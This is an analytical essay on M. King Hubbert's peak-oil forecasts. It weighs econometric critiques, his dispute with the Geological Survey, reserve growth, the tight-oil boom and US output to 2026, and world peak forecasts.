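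### Kaufmann and Cleveland's model

Kaufmann and Cleveland (2001) statistically tested economic and political causes in *Oil Production in the Lower 48 States*. They modelled production from 1938 to 1991 using real oil prices, average production costs and prorationing by the Texas Railroad Commission.

They used a vector error correction model, which suits quantities that drift over decades without returning to a fixed level. It looks for a combination of the quantities that stays fairly stable even though each one drifts. Leaving out constants, the equation for output in such a model looks like this:

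Δ*q*ₜ = *α*(*q*ₜ₋₁ − *β*₁*p*ₜ₋₁ − *β*₂*c*ₜ₋₁ − *β*₃*z*ₜ₋₁) + short-run terms

Here *q* is output, *p* the price, *c* the average cost and *z* the strictness of prorationing. The bracket is the gap between last year's output and the level that price, cost and prorationing would support in the long run. If *α* is negative, output moves back towards that level, and the larger *α* is in absolute value, the faster the gap closes.

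Kaufmann and Cleveland's model accounted for most of the variation in oil output, which moved with prices, costs and prorationing over the long run. They concluded that the accuracy of Hubbert's curve was "fortuitous". With different prices or different prorationing rules in Texas, output would have followed a different curve even though the geology was the same.

This is good evidence against the idea that geology determined the bell shape, but it does not rule out depletion as a cause. Average costs tend to rise as companies use up the cheapest fields, so the model probably includes depletion indirectly, through costs. The model also explains production in hindsight. To use it in 1956, a forecaster would have had to predict decades of prices, costs and Texas regulation, which is arguably harder than estimating the amount of oil.

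Kaufmann and Cleveland found that the simplest economic theory could not reproduce the American record either. In this theory, the economist Harold Hotelling's basic model, owners of a limited resource sell it at a pace that makes their profit per barrel rise at the rate of interest. Kaufmann and Cleveland still thought the damage from shortages might justify more government intervention in the transition away from oil.

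### The dispute with the Geological Survey

Hubbert's forecast looks better next to the official alternative. His main opponent was Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey, the federal agency that estimated the country's mineral resources. In 1962 McKelvey, who became the agency's director in 1971, gave Hubbert's committee at the National Academy of Sciences an official estimate that the country would ultimately produce 590 billion barrels of oil. Hubbert reported the figure but rejected it because he could not reconcile it with the industry's records.

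Hubbert also had a theory about why such estimates had grown. In the National Bureau of Standards volume, he recalled that experts in 1956 had settled on 150 to 200 billion barrels because they assumed it was plenty. He then showed that this total implied a peak within 10 to 15 years, a conclusion that only a much larger total could avoid. By his account, published estimates began to rise within a year, on little new information. This explanation is plausible but self-serving. In Oil & Gas Journal, Cavallo counts seven estimates at or below 200 billion barrels among the 14 from 1956 to 1961 that Hubbert reviewed, so half the experts had not gone above the earlier range.

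McKelvey and Hubbert disagreed partly about what to count. McKelvey wrote in July 1962 that even 590 billion barrels was conservative, because it assumed that companies would recover half the oil in place, and he thought 75 to 85 percent was a reasonable expectation. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* (2005), which reprints a 1970s magazine article on the dispute, puts the implied total at 885 to 1,000 billion barrels. McKelvey's 590 billion at 50 percent recovery means 1,180 billion barrels in place. Applying Hubbert's recovery rate of one third to that amount still gives 393 billion barrels, more than twice Hubbert's 170 billion. Most of the remaining gap must be oil that McKelvey expected companies to find and Hubbert did not.

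Hubbert had a strong argument against inferring so much oil from geology alone. To estimate recoverable oil from the volume of rock in a region, a geologist multiplies that volume by the share that is reservoir rock, the share of reservoir rock that is pore space, the share of pore space that holds oil, and the share of the oil that companies can extract. Three of these factors are known fairly well, and their product is about one hundredth. Only drilling can reveal the share of pore space that holds oil, which was about 95 times as high in the Los Angeles basin (nearly 2 percent) as across the lower 48 states (about 0.02 percent).

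He therefore looked at how much oil each foot of exploratory drilling found. This also dealt with a weakness he acknowledged in his production curves, which is that prices affect how much companies do in any given year. If *D* is the oil discovered so far, *h* the total depth drilled and *K* the ultimate recovery, his simplest model is

d*D*/d*h* = *β*(*K* − *D*)

Each additional foot of drilling finds oil in proportion to what remains undiscovered. The yield per foot therefore falls in a straight line as the oil discovered so far, *D*, increases, and reaches zero when *D* equals the total to be found, *K*. High prices can make companies drill faster, but they do not by themselves increase the yield per foot. The model covered only the kinds of rock that companies knew how to exploit, so it could not anticipate oil from kinds they had not yet learned to use.

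Over the next few decades, events supported Hubbert. The Survey had claimed that the country had enough oil to meet projected consumption beyond the end of the century, but by 1972 imports supplied 27 percent of American demand. Hubbert calculated that a total of 590 billion barrels would have delayed the peak almost to 2000, about thirty years after it occurred. The Survey eventually came closer to his view. Frederic Murphy of the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, said at the 1980 symposium that a later Survey report had essentially supplied the total for Hubbert's model. He also called Hubbert's date for the start of the decline "remarkably accurate".

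McKelvey lost his job during the dispute, and possibly because of it. The Carter administration, which had accepted Hubbert's view of oil, pressed him to resign, effective January 1978. The journal *Science* called this "tantamount to a firing" and expressed concern that it would politicise the Survey. Hubbert was delighted, and wrote to a colleague that McKelvey had been caught in his own misinformation. *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy* blames both men's refusal to compromise for depriving the country of a balanced assessment.

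The comparison of totals is less one-sided than that of dates. Production has already exceeded Hubbert's totals, while 590 billion barrels looks very high but can't be proved wrong until production has stopped for good. Richard Gonzalez, a more moderate critic, has done better than either man. In 1957 he cited an Interior Department estimate of 300 billion barrels because he thought Hubbert's figures were too low. With 239 billion produced by 2021 and output still high, that estimate may turn out to be close. Hubbert replied that even 300 billion barrels would delay the peak only to about 1978, and his own forecast was closer to the actual date.

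### Deming's verdict and the defence

Deming concludes that the recovery after 2008 "effectively falsified" the theory. His paper is a polemic as well as a technical note. He spends pages on Hubbert's enthusiasm for technocracy and blames the fear of scarcity for decades of bad energy policy. Hubbert's politics may explain why he wanted to believe in limits, but they are irrelevant to whether he measured those limits correctly.

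Two of Deming's arguments do not depend on politics. The first is that a bell-shaped production history does not prove that a resource is exhausted. Production of anthracite, a hard coal, in Pennsylvania closely followed a symmetrical Hubbert curve, but it fell because buyers stopped wanting anthracite, and plenty remains. The second is that no single curve can predict when a resource will be exhausted if another peak can always follow, and Hubbert conceded that production could have several maxima.

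A letter in Oil & Gas Journal's *Letters* (2003) uses the same concession to defend Hubbert. Its writer says that Hubbert's main point was the fixed amount of fuel in the ground, that he allowed for infinitely many curve shapes, and that the bell is only an idealised picture. This reading reconciles his theory with the rise after 2008, but it also means that the 1970 peak is no evidence for the theory, which would allow any number of peaks at any time. To credit him with the date, his defenders have to accept the single curve that produced it, and that curve ruled out a higher peak in 2018.

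Hubbert's forecast is easier to defend on narrower grounds. He identified a real turning point in the production of ordinary American oil when most of the industry expected no shortage before 2000, and the decline that followed lasted 38 years. Deming calls this a "short-term trend", but it lasted longer than most careers in the oil industry. Someone planning refineries or import terminals in 1962 would have done much better with Hubbert's forecast than with the Survey's, though anyone who relied on it in 2008 would have done very badly. Deming is right that the theory failed as a law about the whole life of a resource, but such a method can still be useful for a decade or two.

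### How much one hit should count

The peak of 1970 should raise confidence in Hubbert's method only to the extent that a peak around then was more likely if the method works than if it does not. Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially gives the method a 20 percent chance of being sound, and that a sound method has a 60 percent chance of predicting a peak to within a few years. Suppose also that an unsound method has a 25 percent chance of doing so by luck, since imports, quotas and prices could also have produced a peak around then.

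Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds by the ratio of these two chances. The initial odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the ratio is 0.60/0.25 = 2.4, so the new odds are 0.6, a probability of 37.5 percent. One success has nearly doubled the person's confidence in the method, but the method is still probably unsound.

The result changes if the method has produced several forecasts and people remember only the successes. A later reader then learns only that at least one forecast came true. With three independent forecasts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936 for a sound method and 1 − 0.75³ = 0.578 for an unsound one, so the ratio drops to 1.6.

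| What the person learns | Ratio of chances | Confidence, starting from 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The only forecast came true | 2.4 | 37.5 percent |
| At least one of three came true | 1.6 | 29 percent |
| At least one of ten came true | 1.06 | 21 percent |
| One of three came true and two failed | 0.68 | 15 percent |

When someone makes ten forecasts, one remembered success is almost no evidence that the method is sound, because even an unsound method would nearly always produce one. If the failures are also known, confidence in the method can fall below where it started. Hubbert made eight forecasts in 1956 alone, including a second date for the peak of American oil production. His date for the peak of gas production hardly counts as an independent success, because gas production depended so much on oil production.

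Hubbert's defenders can fairly object that 25 percent is too high. In 1962, with so many wells idle and output still rising, few people would have put the chance of a peak by 1970 anywhere near that figure. If the right figure is 5 percent, the ratio becomes 12 and a single successful forecast raises confidence from 20 to 75 percent. The low figure fits what oilmen believed at the time, but they were underrating the competition from imports. By Cavallo's account, imports would have ended the growth of American production in 1957 if the government had not intervened.

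## Fixed amounts and recoverable amounts: how price and technique enlarge supply

Hubbert's premise of a fixed supply is true of oil in place, but his forecasts used ultimate recovery, which depends on future prices and methods as well as geology. A forecaster can treat ultimate recovery as constant only if prices and methods change little over the forecast period.

### Resources as appraisals

The economist Erich Zimmermann made the general objection in *World Resources and Industries* (1933), more than twenty years before Hubbert's talk. He argued that the word "resource" refers to a use people can make of a substance, not to the substance itself. Something that nobody wants or knows how to use is only "neutral stuff". It becomes a resource when someone finds a use for it, and can stop being one if that use disappears. On this view, any figure for a resource is an appraisal that can change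 while the substance stays the same.

Uranium, for example, was mostly a by-product of radium mining when Zimmermann's book came out, and its main use was to colour glass and pottery. By 1956, Hubbert was counting on it to replace fossil fuels, although the uranium in the ground had not changed. In effect, he accepted Zimmermann's point for uranium but not for oil.

McKelvey, Hubbert's opponent at the Geological Survey, turned the idea into a classification in *Mineral Resource Estimates and Public Policy* (1972). The classification sorts mineral deposits by how certain geologists are that they exist and by whether companies can extract them at a profit.

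| | Identified | Undiscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable at present prices and with present methods | Reserves, such as the 30.0 billion barrels of proved American oil in 1956 | Ordinary fields that geologists expect companies to find |
| Too expensive at present | Known deposits that nobody can extract at a profit, such as oil shale | Deposits that geologists only infer, and that would cost too much anyway |

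The four cells together make up the resource base, the supply that producers could draw on as prices and techniques change. Exploration moves oil from the right-hand column to the left, and a higher price or a cheaper method moves it from the bottom row to the top without any new discovery.

Oil reserves can also shrink when the price falls. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) found that American proved reserves fell by about 12 percent in 2015, mainly because the price of oil had roughly halved. The oil was still in the ground, but companies could no longer count it as profitable to extract.

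Geologists had known since the 1950s that the Bakken, a rock formation under North Dakota and Montana, held oil. In 1995 the US Geological Survey estimated that companies could recover 151 million barrels of undiscovered oil there. In 2008 it raised the estimate to 3.65 billion barrels, about 24 times as much, because companies had learned a different way to drill the rock.

The classification is a weak forecasting tool because it contains no dates. Oil in the bottom row might become profitable in five years, in fifty or never. Nobody could tell from McKelvey's estimate of 590 billion barrels how much of that oil would be on sale in 1975.

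### Getting more out of old fields

The recovery factor is the share of the oil in place that producers extract over a field's life. It is well below 100 percent because oil clings to the rock and the pressure that pushes it towards the wells falls as the field is drained. Producers can raise the recovery factor by drilling more wells between the old ones or by pumping in water, gas or steam.

When they do, the field's estimated ultimate recovery rises. Reserve growth is the name for such increases in fields that companies have already discovered. A small change in the recovery factor can make a very large difference to an old field, as in this invented example:

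| Million barrels | One-third recovered | One-half recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Oil in place | 900 | 900 |
| Ultimate recovery | 300 | 450 |
| Already extracted | 250 | 250 |
| Still to come | 50 | 200 |

Ultimate recovery rises by half, but the remaining recoverable oil quadruples, because producers had already extracted most of the first 300 million barrels.

The oil economist M. A. Adelman often cited the Kern River field in California. In 1942, more than forty years after its discovery, engineers estimated its remaining reserves at 54 million barrels. Over the next 44 years it produced 736 million barrels, and by then the estimate of what remained had risen to about 970 million. Much of the gain came from injecting steam, which thins the field's heavy oil so that it can flow.

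For the whole country, the same change would raise ultimate recovery from Hubbert's 150 billion barrels to 225 billion, out of the 450 billion that his figures imply were in place. The extra 75 billion would last 31 years at the 1955 rate of production. Adding them to the logistic equation, with Hubbert's figures for 1955, moves the peak from 1964 to 1975.

Even eleven years probably overstates the delay. The equation assumes the additional oil is available from the start, but producers raise the recovery factor slowly, as Hubbert pointed out in 1956, and often when a field is already in decline.

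Peak-oil forecasters such as Laherrère also reply that some reserve growth is only an effect of bookkeeping. American companies may report as proved only the oil they are reasonably certain to extract, so the first figure for a field is usually too low, and later increases are partly corrections. This is a fair point about the statistics, and it is why these forecasters prefer estimates that include probable oil from the start. But bookkeeping explains little of the increase at Kern River, which came decades after the field's discovery and depended on a method that nobody was using there in 1942.

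### Adelman's account and Hubbert's reply

Adelman, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the total amount of oil underground was irrelevant because it didn't affect anyone's decisions. In *The Economics of Petroleum Supply* (1993), he described proved reserves as an inventory that companies keep refilling. They invest in finding and developing new oil as long as they expect a barrel to sell for more than it costs them. When they no longer expect that, they stop investing and leave the remaining oil underground.

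American oil production fits the view of proved reserves as an inventory. The United States had 30.0 billion barrels of proved reserves at the start of 1956 and has since produced around 200 billion, nearly seven times as much.

In Adelman's account, growing scarcity would show up as a rising cost of replacing each barrel. Depletion raises that cost because companies tend to use the best deposits first, while new knowledge lowers it. Either effect can be stronger for a time, so an estimate of the total amount of oil is not enough to predict whether the cost will rise or fall.

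Hubbert's reply to this kind of argument was that opinions do not change what is underground. He also argued, at the National Bureau of Standards symposium in 1980, that once extracting a barrel of oil takes more energy than the barrel contains, producers will stop extracting oil for energy, whatever its price.

The energy limit is real but less strict than it sounds, because a producer can sensibly burn cheap natural gas to obtain a smaller amount of energy as liquid fuel, which is worth more to drivers and airlines. The first part of the reply does not answer the economists. They agreed that opinions do not change the amount of oil in place, but Hubbert's *K* was ultimate recovery, and any estimate of that includes an opinion about future prices and methods, even if only that they will stay much the same.

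Adelman's account is also incomplete, because it gives no quantity or date. In 1973, a government could have learned from it only that a recovery in American production depended on costs. By Adelman's own test, American oil was becoming scarcer at the time, because it was getting more expensive to find and develop in the lower 48 states.

### The drilling boom of the 1970s

If price alone could enlarge supply, it should have done so between 1973 and 1981. The average price of American oil at the well rose from about $4 a barrel to about $32, roughly a fourfold increase after inflation. The number of rigs drilling for oil and gas rose from about 1,200 in 1973 to more than 4,500 at the end of 1981, which is still the record.

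Production in the lower 48 states fell to around 7 million barrels a day by the end of the 1970s, about a quarter below the 1970 peak, and stayed near that level until the oil price collapsed in 1986. Then production started falling again.

Thousands of extra wells drilled during the boom held production in the lower 48 states level for several years, when Hubbert's 1962 equation had it falling steeply. The states produced around 2.5 billion barrels in 1985, compared with about 2.0 billion under the equation. This was a small gain for a fourfold price rise. Price controls, which lasted in some form until January 1981, had weakened the incentive, but the main problem was that companies were using familiar methods to drill more holes in the same kinds of rock, where Hubbert had already found that the yield from each foot of exploratory drilling was falling.

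Oil shale, which Hubbert had listed separately at 1,000 billion barrels, was a more expensive disappointment. The rock contains a solid called kerogen instead of liquid oil, and companies have to heat it to several hundred degrees. Because of high prices and federal support, Exxon set out to build a huge project in Colorado, but it abandoned the project in May 1982 as costs rose and oil prices weakened. After seventy years and several periods of very high prices, American oil shale is still not a significant source of fuel, and its trillion barrels remain in the bottom row of McKelvey's table.

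High energy prices did, however, lead to research that eventually increased supply. The federal government began studying gas in shale in the 1970s, and in 1980 Congress created a tax credit for gas that was hard to extract from rock. These efforts helped companies develop the methods that reversed the decline in American oil production, but this took about 35 years from the 1973 embargo, and nobody could have counted on it.

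### How tight oil works

Tight oil is held in rock so impermeable that the oil flows only after the rock is fractured. People often call it shale oil, which is easily confused with oil shale, a rock that must be heated to produce oil. Tight oil is already liquid, so the shale boom used none of the 1,000 billion barrels that Hubbert attributed to oil shale.

In an ordinary reservoir, oil seeps through connected pores towards a well from a long way off. Tight rock can be thousands of times less permeable, so a vertical well drains only the rock close to it and soon yields almost nothing. Companies get around this in three steps:

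1. Drill down a mile or two, then turn the well and follow the oil-bearing layer sideways. If the layer is 100 feet thick and the well runs along it for 10,000 feet, the well touches a hundred times as much of the layer as a vertical one would.
2. Pump in water at a pressure high enough to crack the rock, one section of the well at a time. The cracks give the oil a short route out of rock that it could hardly cross otherwise.
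3. Add sand to the water. The grains hold the cracks open after the pressure drops.

The second step relies partly on Hubbert's own research. In 1957 he and David Willis showed that cracks open in the direction the surrounding rock squeezes least. Deep underground, that direction is usually horizontal, so the cracks are usually vertical. Engineers drill wells in that direction so that the cracks cross the well and reach rock on both sides.

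Neither horizontal drilling nor fracturing was new. Companies had been fracturing wells commercially since 1949, and horizontal wells were in regular use by the 1980s. Mitchell Energy, a Texas gas company, spent most of two decades trying to get gas out of the Barnett shale before it found a cheap way of fracturing it in the late 1990s. Other companies then combined the technique with horizontal wells and tried the combination on oil.

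They did so as prices were rising. The American benchmark price averaged about $31 a barrel in 2003 and about $100 in 2008, and after a slump it returned to around $95 from 2011 to 2013. Those prices made expensive early wells worth drilling. Companies drilled thousands of similar wells, varying the length, the spacing and the amount of sand until they knew what worked. Exploring for ordinary oil offers fewer chances to learn this way, because each field is different and large ones are rare.

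Drillers kept learning long after prices had fallen. The United States had 13 percent fewer oil rigs at the end of 2025 than at the start, according to Rigzone's *EIA Sees USA Crude Oil Production Dropping in 2026, 2027* (2026), yet output reached a record that year because each well produced more.

Tight wells usually leave more than nine-tenths of the oil behind. Their output also declines quickly, often by more than 60 percent in the first year, because the oil near the cracks comes out first and little flows in to replace it. Companies have to keep drilling to hold output level, so total production depends heavily on how many wells they drilled in the past year or two. After the price fell in 2014 and 2015, American output dropped by 551,000 barrels a day in 2016, then rose by 464,000 in 2017 (EIA, *U.S. production of crude oil grew 5% in 2017*, 2018). Because the production curve follows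 recent investment so closely, it is even harder to estimate total recoverable oil from its shape.

### American output since 2008

EIA's *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018, surpassing the previous record* (2019) attributes the growth in production over the previous ten years mainly to horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing in tight rock.

| Year | Crude oil output, million barrels a day |
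|---|---|
| 1970 | 9.64 |
| 2008 | About 5.0 |
| 2018 | 10.96 |
| 2019 | 12.3 |
| 2020 | 11.3 |
| 2023 | 12.94 |
| 2024 | 13.24 |
| 2025 | 13.66 |
| 2026 | 13.85 (forecast) |

The 1970 figure comes from NS Energy (2019), and the 2019 figure from EIA's *U.S. Crude Oil Supply & Disposition*. The most recent figures are still changing. EIA put 2025 output at 4.96 billion barrels, or 13.59 million a day, in its annual table of July 2026, and later raised the daily figure to 13.66 million. Trend's *Global oil production to rise to 80.87M barrels in 2027* (2026) gives the higher figure and the November forecast for 2026.

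Output in 2025 was therefore about 42 percent above the 1970 record and more than two and a half times the 2008 low. Total production since 1859 has reached about 260 billion barrels. At the current rate, it would pass Gonzalez's 300 billion in about eight years and McKelvey's 590 billion in more than sixty.

Texas, which Hubbert expected to peak in about 1965, produced 2.1 billion barrels in 2025, close to what the whole country produced in 1955. Ohio produced 51 million barrels, nearly twice its 2019 output.

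Hubbert's defenders can answer that he was forecasting ordinary crude oil, and that ordinary crude did keep declining. The figures partly support them. Tight oil made up around 60 percent of American output in 2018, according to Enerdata's *US crude oil production increased by 17% in 2018*. The other 40 percent, about 4.4 million barrels a day, was less than the country produced at its low point in 2008, so new methods had added tight oil without reviving the production of ordinary crude.

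Alaska, where production is mostly conventional, also looks like a depleted region. Its output peaked at 2.0 million barrels a day in the 1980s and then fell for decades. EIA (2026) expects two new projects to raise it to 505,000 barrels a day in 2027, the most since 2014 but only a quarter of the peak.

The defence preserves the geological claim but gives up most of the forecast's practical value. The amount of oil that companies could recover with the methods of 1956 may well be fixed, but only because the definition excludes everything they learned later. People who worried about a peak wanted to know how much oil the country would produce, and refineries use tight oil too. Even on the narrower definition, the total was too low. Hubbert's 1962 equation gives about 0.3 billion barrels for 2018, while actual production from outside tight rock was about 1.6 billion, although that figure includes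 Alaska.

The additional supply has also been expensive. In March 2026, oil executives said they needed an average of $69 a barrel to break even on a new well in the Midland Basin and $63 in the Delaware Basin, according to EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). These basins are the two largest parts of the Permian, a region of Texas and New Mexico that produces about half of American crude. In 1970 American oil sold for a little over $3 a barrel, or about $26 in 2025 money. The cost of producing it was lower, because that price included a profit and import quotas were holding it up.

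By this measure, new oil from the country's most productive region costs well over twice what buyers paid at the time of the old peak, so new techniques prevented a physical shortage but did not bring back cheap oil. Investors bore part of the cost, because for much of the 2010s many shale companies spent more on drilling than they earned.

### The price rise of 2026

War in the Persian Gulf produced an unplanned test of how American output responds to price. In January 2026, EIA expected oil to stay cheap, with Brent, the international benchmark, at about $54 a barrel in 2027 (Rigzone, *EIA Sees Brent Price Dropping in 2026, 2027*, 2026). It therefore expected companies to drill less and American output to fall to 13.25 million barrels a day that year.

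The war closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping from 28 February, and Brent averaged $103 in March, according to Rigzone's *EIA Boosts 2026 Brent Oil Price Projection to $96* (2026). EIA's forecasts of American output then changed as follows:

| Month of forecast | Output in 2026, million barrels a day | Output in 2027, million barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 13.59 | 13.25 |
| February | 13.60 | 13.32 |
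| June | 13.72 | 14.15 |
| July | 13.78 | 14.03 |
| October | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| November | 13.85 | 14.30 |

The February figures come from Rigzone's *EIA Still Sees USA Oil Output Falling Next Year* (2026), and the June and July figures from its *EIA Pushes 2026 USA Oil Output Forecast Closer to 14MM Bpd* (2026). By October, EIA was forecasting record oil output instead of a decline, and its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) put Brent at $84 for 2027. EIA kept the output forecast in November, with Brent at $86, a price given in WAM's *U.S. crude oil production reaches a record 14.3 million barrels per day* (2026).

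Nearly all of the forecast revision seems to reflect drilling on land. Between January and July, EIA raised its 2027 forecast by 780,000 barrels a day. The whole increase was in the region that produces most tight oil, the lower 48 states excluding the Gulf of Mexico. The forecasts for Alaska and the Gulf did not change. The revision to past data accounts for only about 50,000 barrels a day of the increase.

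EIA assumes a price response when it makes a forecast, so the forecast is weak evidence of one and actual output is a better test. In January the agency expected output of 13.47 million barrels a day in the third quarter of 2026 and 13.50 million in the fourth. Output in September was 13.99 million, according to Oil Market Daily's *At 13.99 Million Barrels a Day, U.S. Crude Output Edged Up* (2026). It averaged 14.05 million in the four weeks to 27 November, according to Report.az's *US oil production hits record 14.088 million barrels per day* (2026), though EIA often revises these weekly estimates.

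By November, output was about 4 percent above the January forecast, while the price was roughly twice what EIA had expected for that quarter. Producers responded within months, unlike in the 1970s, but only slightly. EIA's forecasts for 2027 imply a stronger response, with about 8 percent more oil at a price 55 percent higher.

Even this response took time. In April, with prices already above $100, EIA lowered its 2026 production forecast to 13.51 million barrels a day. In May it expected shale producers to take several months to react (OGJ, *EIA*, 2026). By late September the country had 599 active oil and gas rigs, 50 more than a year earlier (Tretbar, *News From the Oil Patch; Crude production to new records*, 2026).

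Some of the growth in 2026 was not a response to the war. In the first half of the year, output was about 300,000 barrels a day higher than a year earlier, and the Gulf of Mexico supplied around 200,000 of that increase. Most of the Gulf's share came from four offshore projects that started up in 2025 after years of planning and construction. EIA had already included the Gulf's growth in its January forecast, so that growth does not explain why output later exceeded the forecast.

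Higher output in 2026 also does not prove that the country will produce more oil in total. Companies that drill faster may only be extracting oil they would otherwise have extracted in 2035. Ultimate recovery rises only if the higher price leads them to drill rock they would never have drilled at $55 or to find cheaper methods, and one year is too short to tell whether it has.

The January forecast is more useful for interpreting a peak. If prices had stayed low, American output would probably have fallen after 2025, as EIA expected, even though the rock was the same. An analyst fitting a logistic curve to that decline would have taken it as evidence that the oil was running out.

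## World peak forecasts and the different meanings of a peak

A country's oil output can fall because foreign oil is cheaper, but the world cannot import oil. A peak in world output should therefore be better evidence of a shortage than the American peak of 1970.

Hubbert made two of the best-known world peak forecasts, and President Jimmy Carter gave his own warning in 1977. In the 1990s a group of oil geologists revived Hubbert's approach, including Colin Campbell, Laherrère, and Kenneth Deffeyes of Princeton, who had worked with Hubbert at Shell. Robert Hirsch, an energy researcher, led a large review for the US Department of Energy in 2005, and Sorrell, Speirs and colleagues (2009) wrote another, *Global Oil Depletion*, for the UK Energy Research Centre.

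| Forecast | Method | Assumed ultimate recovery, billion barrels | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbert, 1956 | Hand-drawn curve with a peak at two and a half times the output of the time | 1,250 | About 2000 | Output passed the predicted height in 1967 and was still growing after 2000 |
| Hubbert, 1974 | Curve that assumed growth would continue | About 2,000 | 1995 | Growth slowed sharply, and no peak came in 1995 |
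| Carter, 1977 | Proved reserves set against growing use | None | Reserves gone by the end of the 1980s | Use fell and reserves grew |
| Campbell and Laherrère, 1998 | Discovery records and curve fitting | 1,800 | Before 2010, for conventional oil | Conventional crude levelled off, but total output kept growing |
| Deffeyes, 2001 | Curve fitted to production and reserves | 2,120 | 2005, or 2003 to 2006 | Same as for Campbell and Laherrère |
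| Hirsch report, 2005 | Survey of other people's forecasts | Various | From 2006 to after 2025 | The early dates failed for total output |
| UK Energy Research Centre, 2009 | Review of studies, data and forecasts | 2,000 to 4,300 | Likely before 2030, for conventional oil | Depends on whether tight oil counts |

### The assumption of continued growth

Hubbert's 1956 forecast was wrong about both the height and the date of the peak. He predicted that world output would peak at 12.5 billion barrels a year, but in 2000 it was about twice that. By his reasoning, faster growth in output should have brought the peak forward, but he had also underestimated the total amount of recoverable oil. Sorrell and colleagues put cumulative production at 1,128 billion barrels by the end of 2007, so the world probably passed his estimated total of 1,250 billion in about 2012. Their count includes some liquids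 from natural gas that Hubbert left out.

In 1974 Hubbert used a larger estimate of the world's total recoverable oil and put the peak in 1995 "if current trends continue", but they did not. World output had been growing by about 7 percent a year, but prices quadrupled after the Arab embargo and rose steeply again after the Iranian revolution of 1979. Drivers bought more efficient cars, and power stations and households switched to other fuels. World crude output fell by about 15 percent between 1979 and 1983 and did not regain its 1979 level until the mid-1990s.

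An analyst in 1983 could easily have mistaken 1979 for the final peak. The slowdown also delayed the halfway point, and so the peak date that Hubbert's method would give, by about eight years, with no change in the estimated total. By the review's figure for cumulative production, the world reached 1,000 billion barrels, half of his 1974 total, in about 2003. Output kept rising after that, so slower growth explains only part of the error.

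Carter's warning depended even more heavily on growth. In a televised speech in April 1977, he said that if world consumption kept rising by 5 percent a year, it could use up all the world's proved reserves by the end of the next decade. That date was too early even at that growth rate, because reserves of roughly 600 billion barrels, with use starting at about 22 billion a year, would have lasted until the mid-1990s. Carter also counted only proved reserves, a mistake Hubbert had avoided.

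By 1990 the world had consumed more than 250 billion additional barrels, and reported proved reserves had grown to about 1,000 billion. Some of that increase is doubtful. Members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, raised their figures sharply in the 1980s, and Campbell suspected they did so to get larger production quotas.

Hubbert's premise of continued growth therefore failed for the world within a few years of his 1974 forecast. An embargo and a revolution had raised oil prices, and the countries involved still had enormous amounts of oil. These facts count against the reply his defenders could make, that the limited supply of oil caused the high prices.

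### Campbell and Laherrère's rising totals

Campbell and Laherrère tried to estimate ultimate recovery more reliably. They used geologists' estimates of field size from a commercial database of oil fields instead of companies' cautious reserve figures. They plotted discoveries against the number of exploratory wells and took the level at which the curve flattened as the total. They expected production to follow discoveries with a delay.

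Their totals kept growing anyway. Oil & Gas Journal's *Petroleum resources pessimism debunked in Hubbert model and Hubbert modelers' assessment* (2003) reports that Campbell's estimate of the total rose from 1,575 billion barrels in 1989 to 1,950 billion in 2002. The world extracted roughly 300 billion barrels in between, so by Campbell's figures more oil remained in 2002 than in 1989. In 30 of 57 countries, the oil already discovered exceeded the two men's 1997 estimate of all the oil the country would ever have.

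The article's best example is from the Middle East, where Laherrère counted 1,920 exploratory wells that had found 723 billion barrels by 1980, and another 1,760 that had found only 32 billion by 2000. He concluded that explorers had little left to find there. But war and sanctions had cut the number of rigs in Iran and Iraq from about 80 to 20, while companies were drilling more in Oman, Syria and Yemen, where geologists expected less oil. The larger producers also had decades of reserves and little reason to pay for more exploration.

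The same problem affects Hubbert's measure of oil found per foot of drilling. A falling yield is evidence of depletion only if companies are free to drill in the most promising places. This was roughly true in the United States but clearly not in the Middle East, which held most of the world's known oil.

### The two reviews

The Hirsch report listed a dozen or so forecasts of the peak without choosing a date, and examined what would happen if governments began a crash programme of efficient vehicles and substitute fuels. If they started when production peaked, the world would be short of liquid fuel for more than twenty years. Starting ten years earlier would cut the shortage to about a decade, and starting twenty years earlier might avoid it.

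Since several forecasters expected a peak within twenty years, the report in effect advised starting preparations at once, whichever forecaster was right. This was a sensible way to handle an uncertain date, but the report gave too little weight to what drillers and drivers would do on their own in response to higher prices. Hirsch later committed to a date, forecasting in 2010 that world output would begin to decline by 2015, but it did not.

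The UK Energy Research Centre asked the narrower question of whether physical depletion would constrain the world supply of conventional oil before 2030. Sorrell, Brandt and colleagues reviewed over 500 studies, analysed industry data and compared existing forecasts. They took advice from experts with a range of views and supported their main report with seven technical reports. They did not examine the economic effects of a shortage or how much fuel other sources could supply.

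The case for a peak starts with individual fields. The world had about 70,000 oil fields, but about 25 of them supplied a quarter of its crude and 100 supplied half. Most of these giant fields were old. Output from fields past their peak was falling by at least 6.5 percent a year, and output from all existing fields by at least 4 percent. Companies therefore had to add about 3 million barrels a day of new capacity each year just to keep production level.

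They also criticized curve fitting, writing that it had often ignored reserve growth and new cycles of discovery and so produced "excessively pessimistic" forecasts. They thought most reserve growth was real and refused to dismiss the highest estimates of ultimate recovery.

Even so, the wide range of totals had a limited effect on the date. With totals from 2,000 to 4,300 billion barrels and various curve shapes, the forecast peak for conventional oil fell between 2009 and 2031. More than doubling the total delayed the peak by 22 years, or about three and a half days for each extra billion barrels. At that rate, finding as much oil as Britain had ever produced, about 24 billion barrels, would delay the world peak by less than three months.

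The review concluded that:

- a peak in conventional oil production before 2030 "appears likely", with a "significant risk" of one before 2020;
- forecasts of a later peak rest on assumptions that are "at best optimistic and at worst implausible", and anyone making such a forecast should show how those assumptions could hold or why the physical constraints do not apply;
- there are too many uncertainties to justify a precise date;
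- large amounts of additional oil may exist, but companies will probably extract them slowly and at high cost;
- governments should take the risk seriously, because substitutes and efficiency improvements take a long time to develop.

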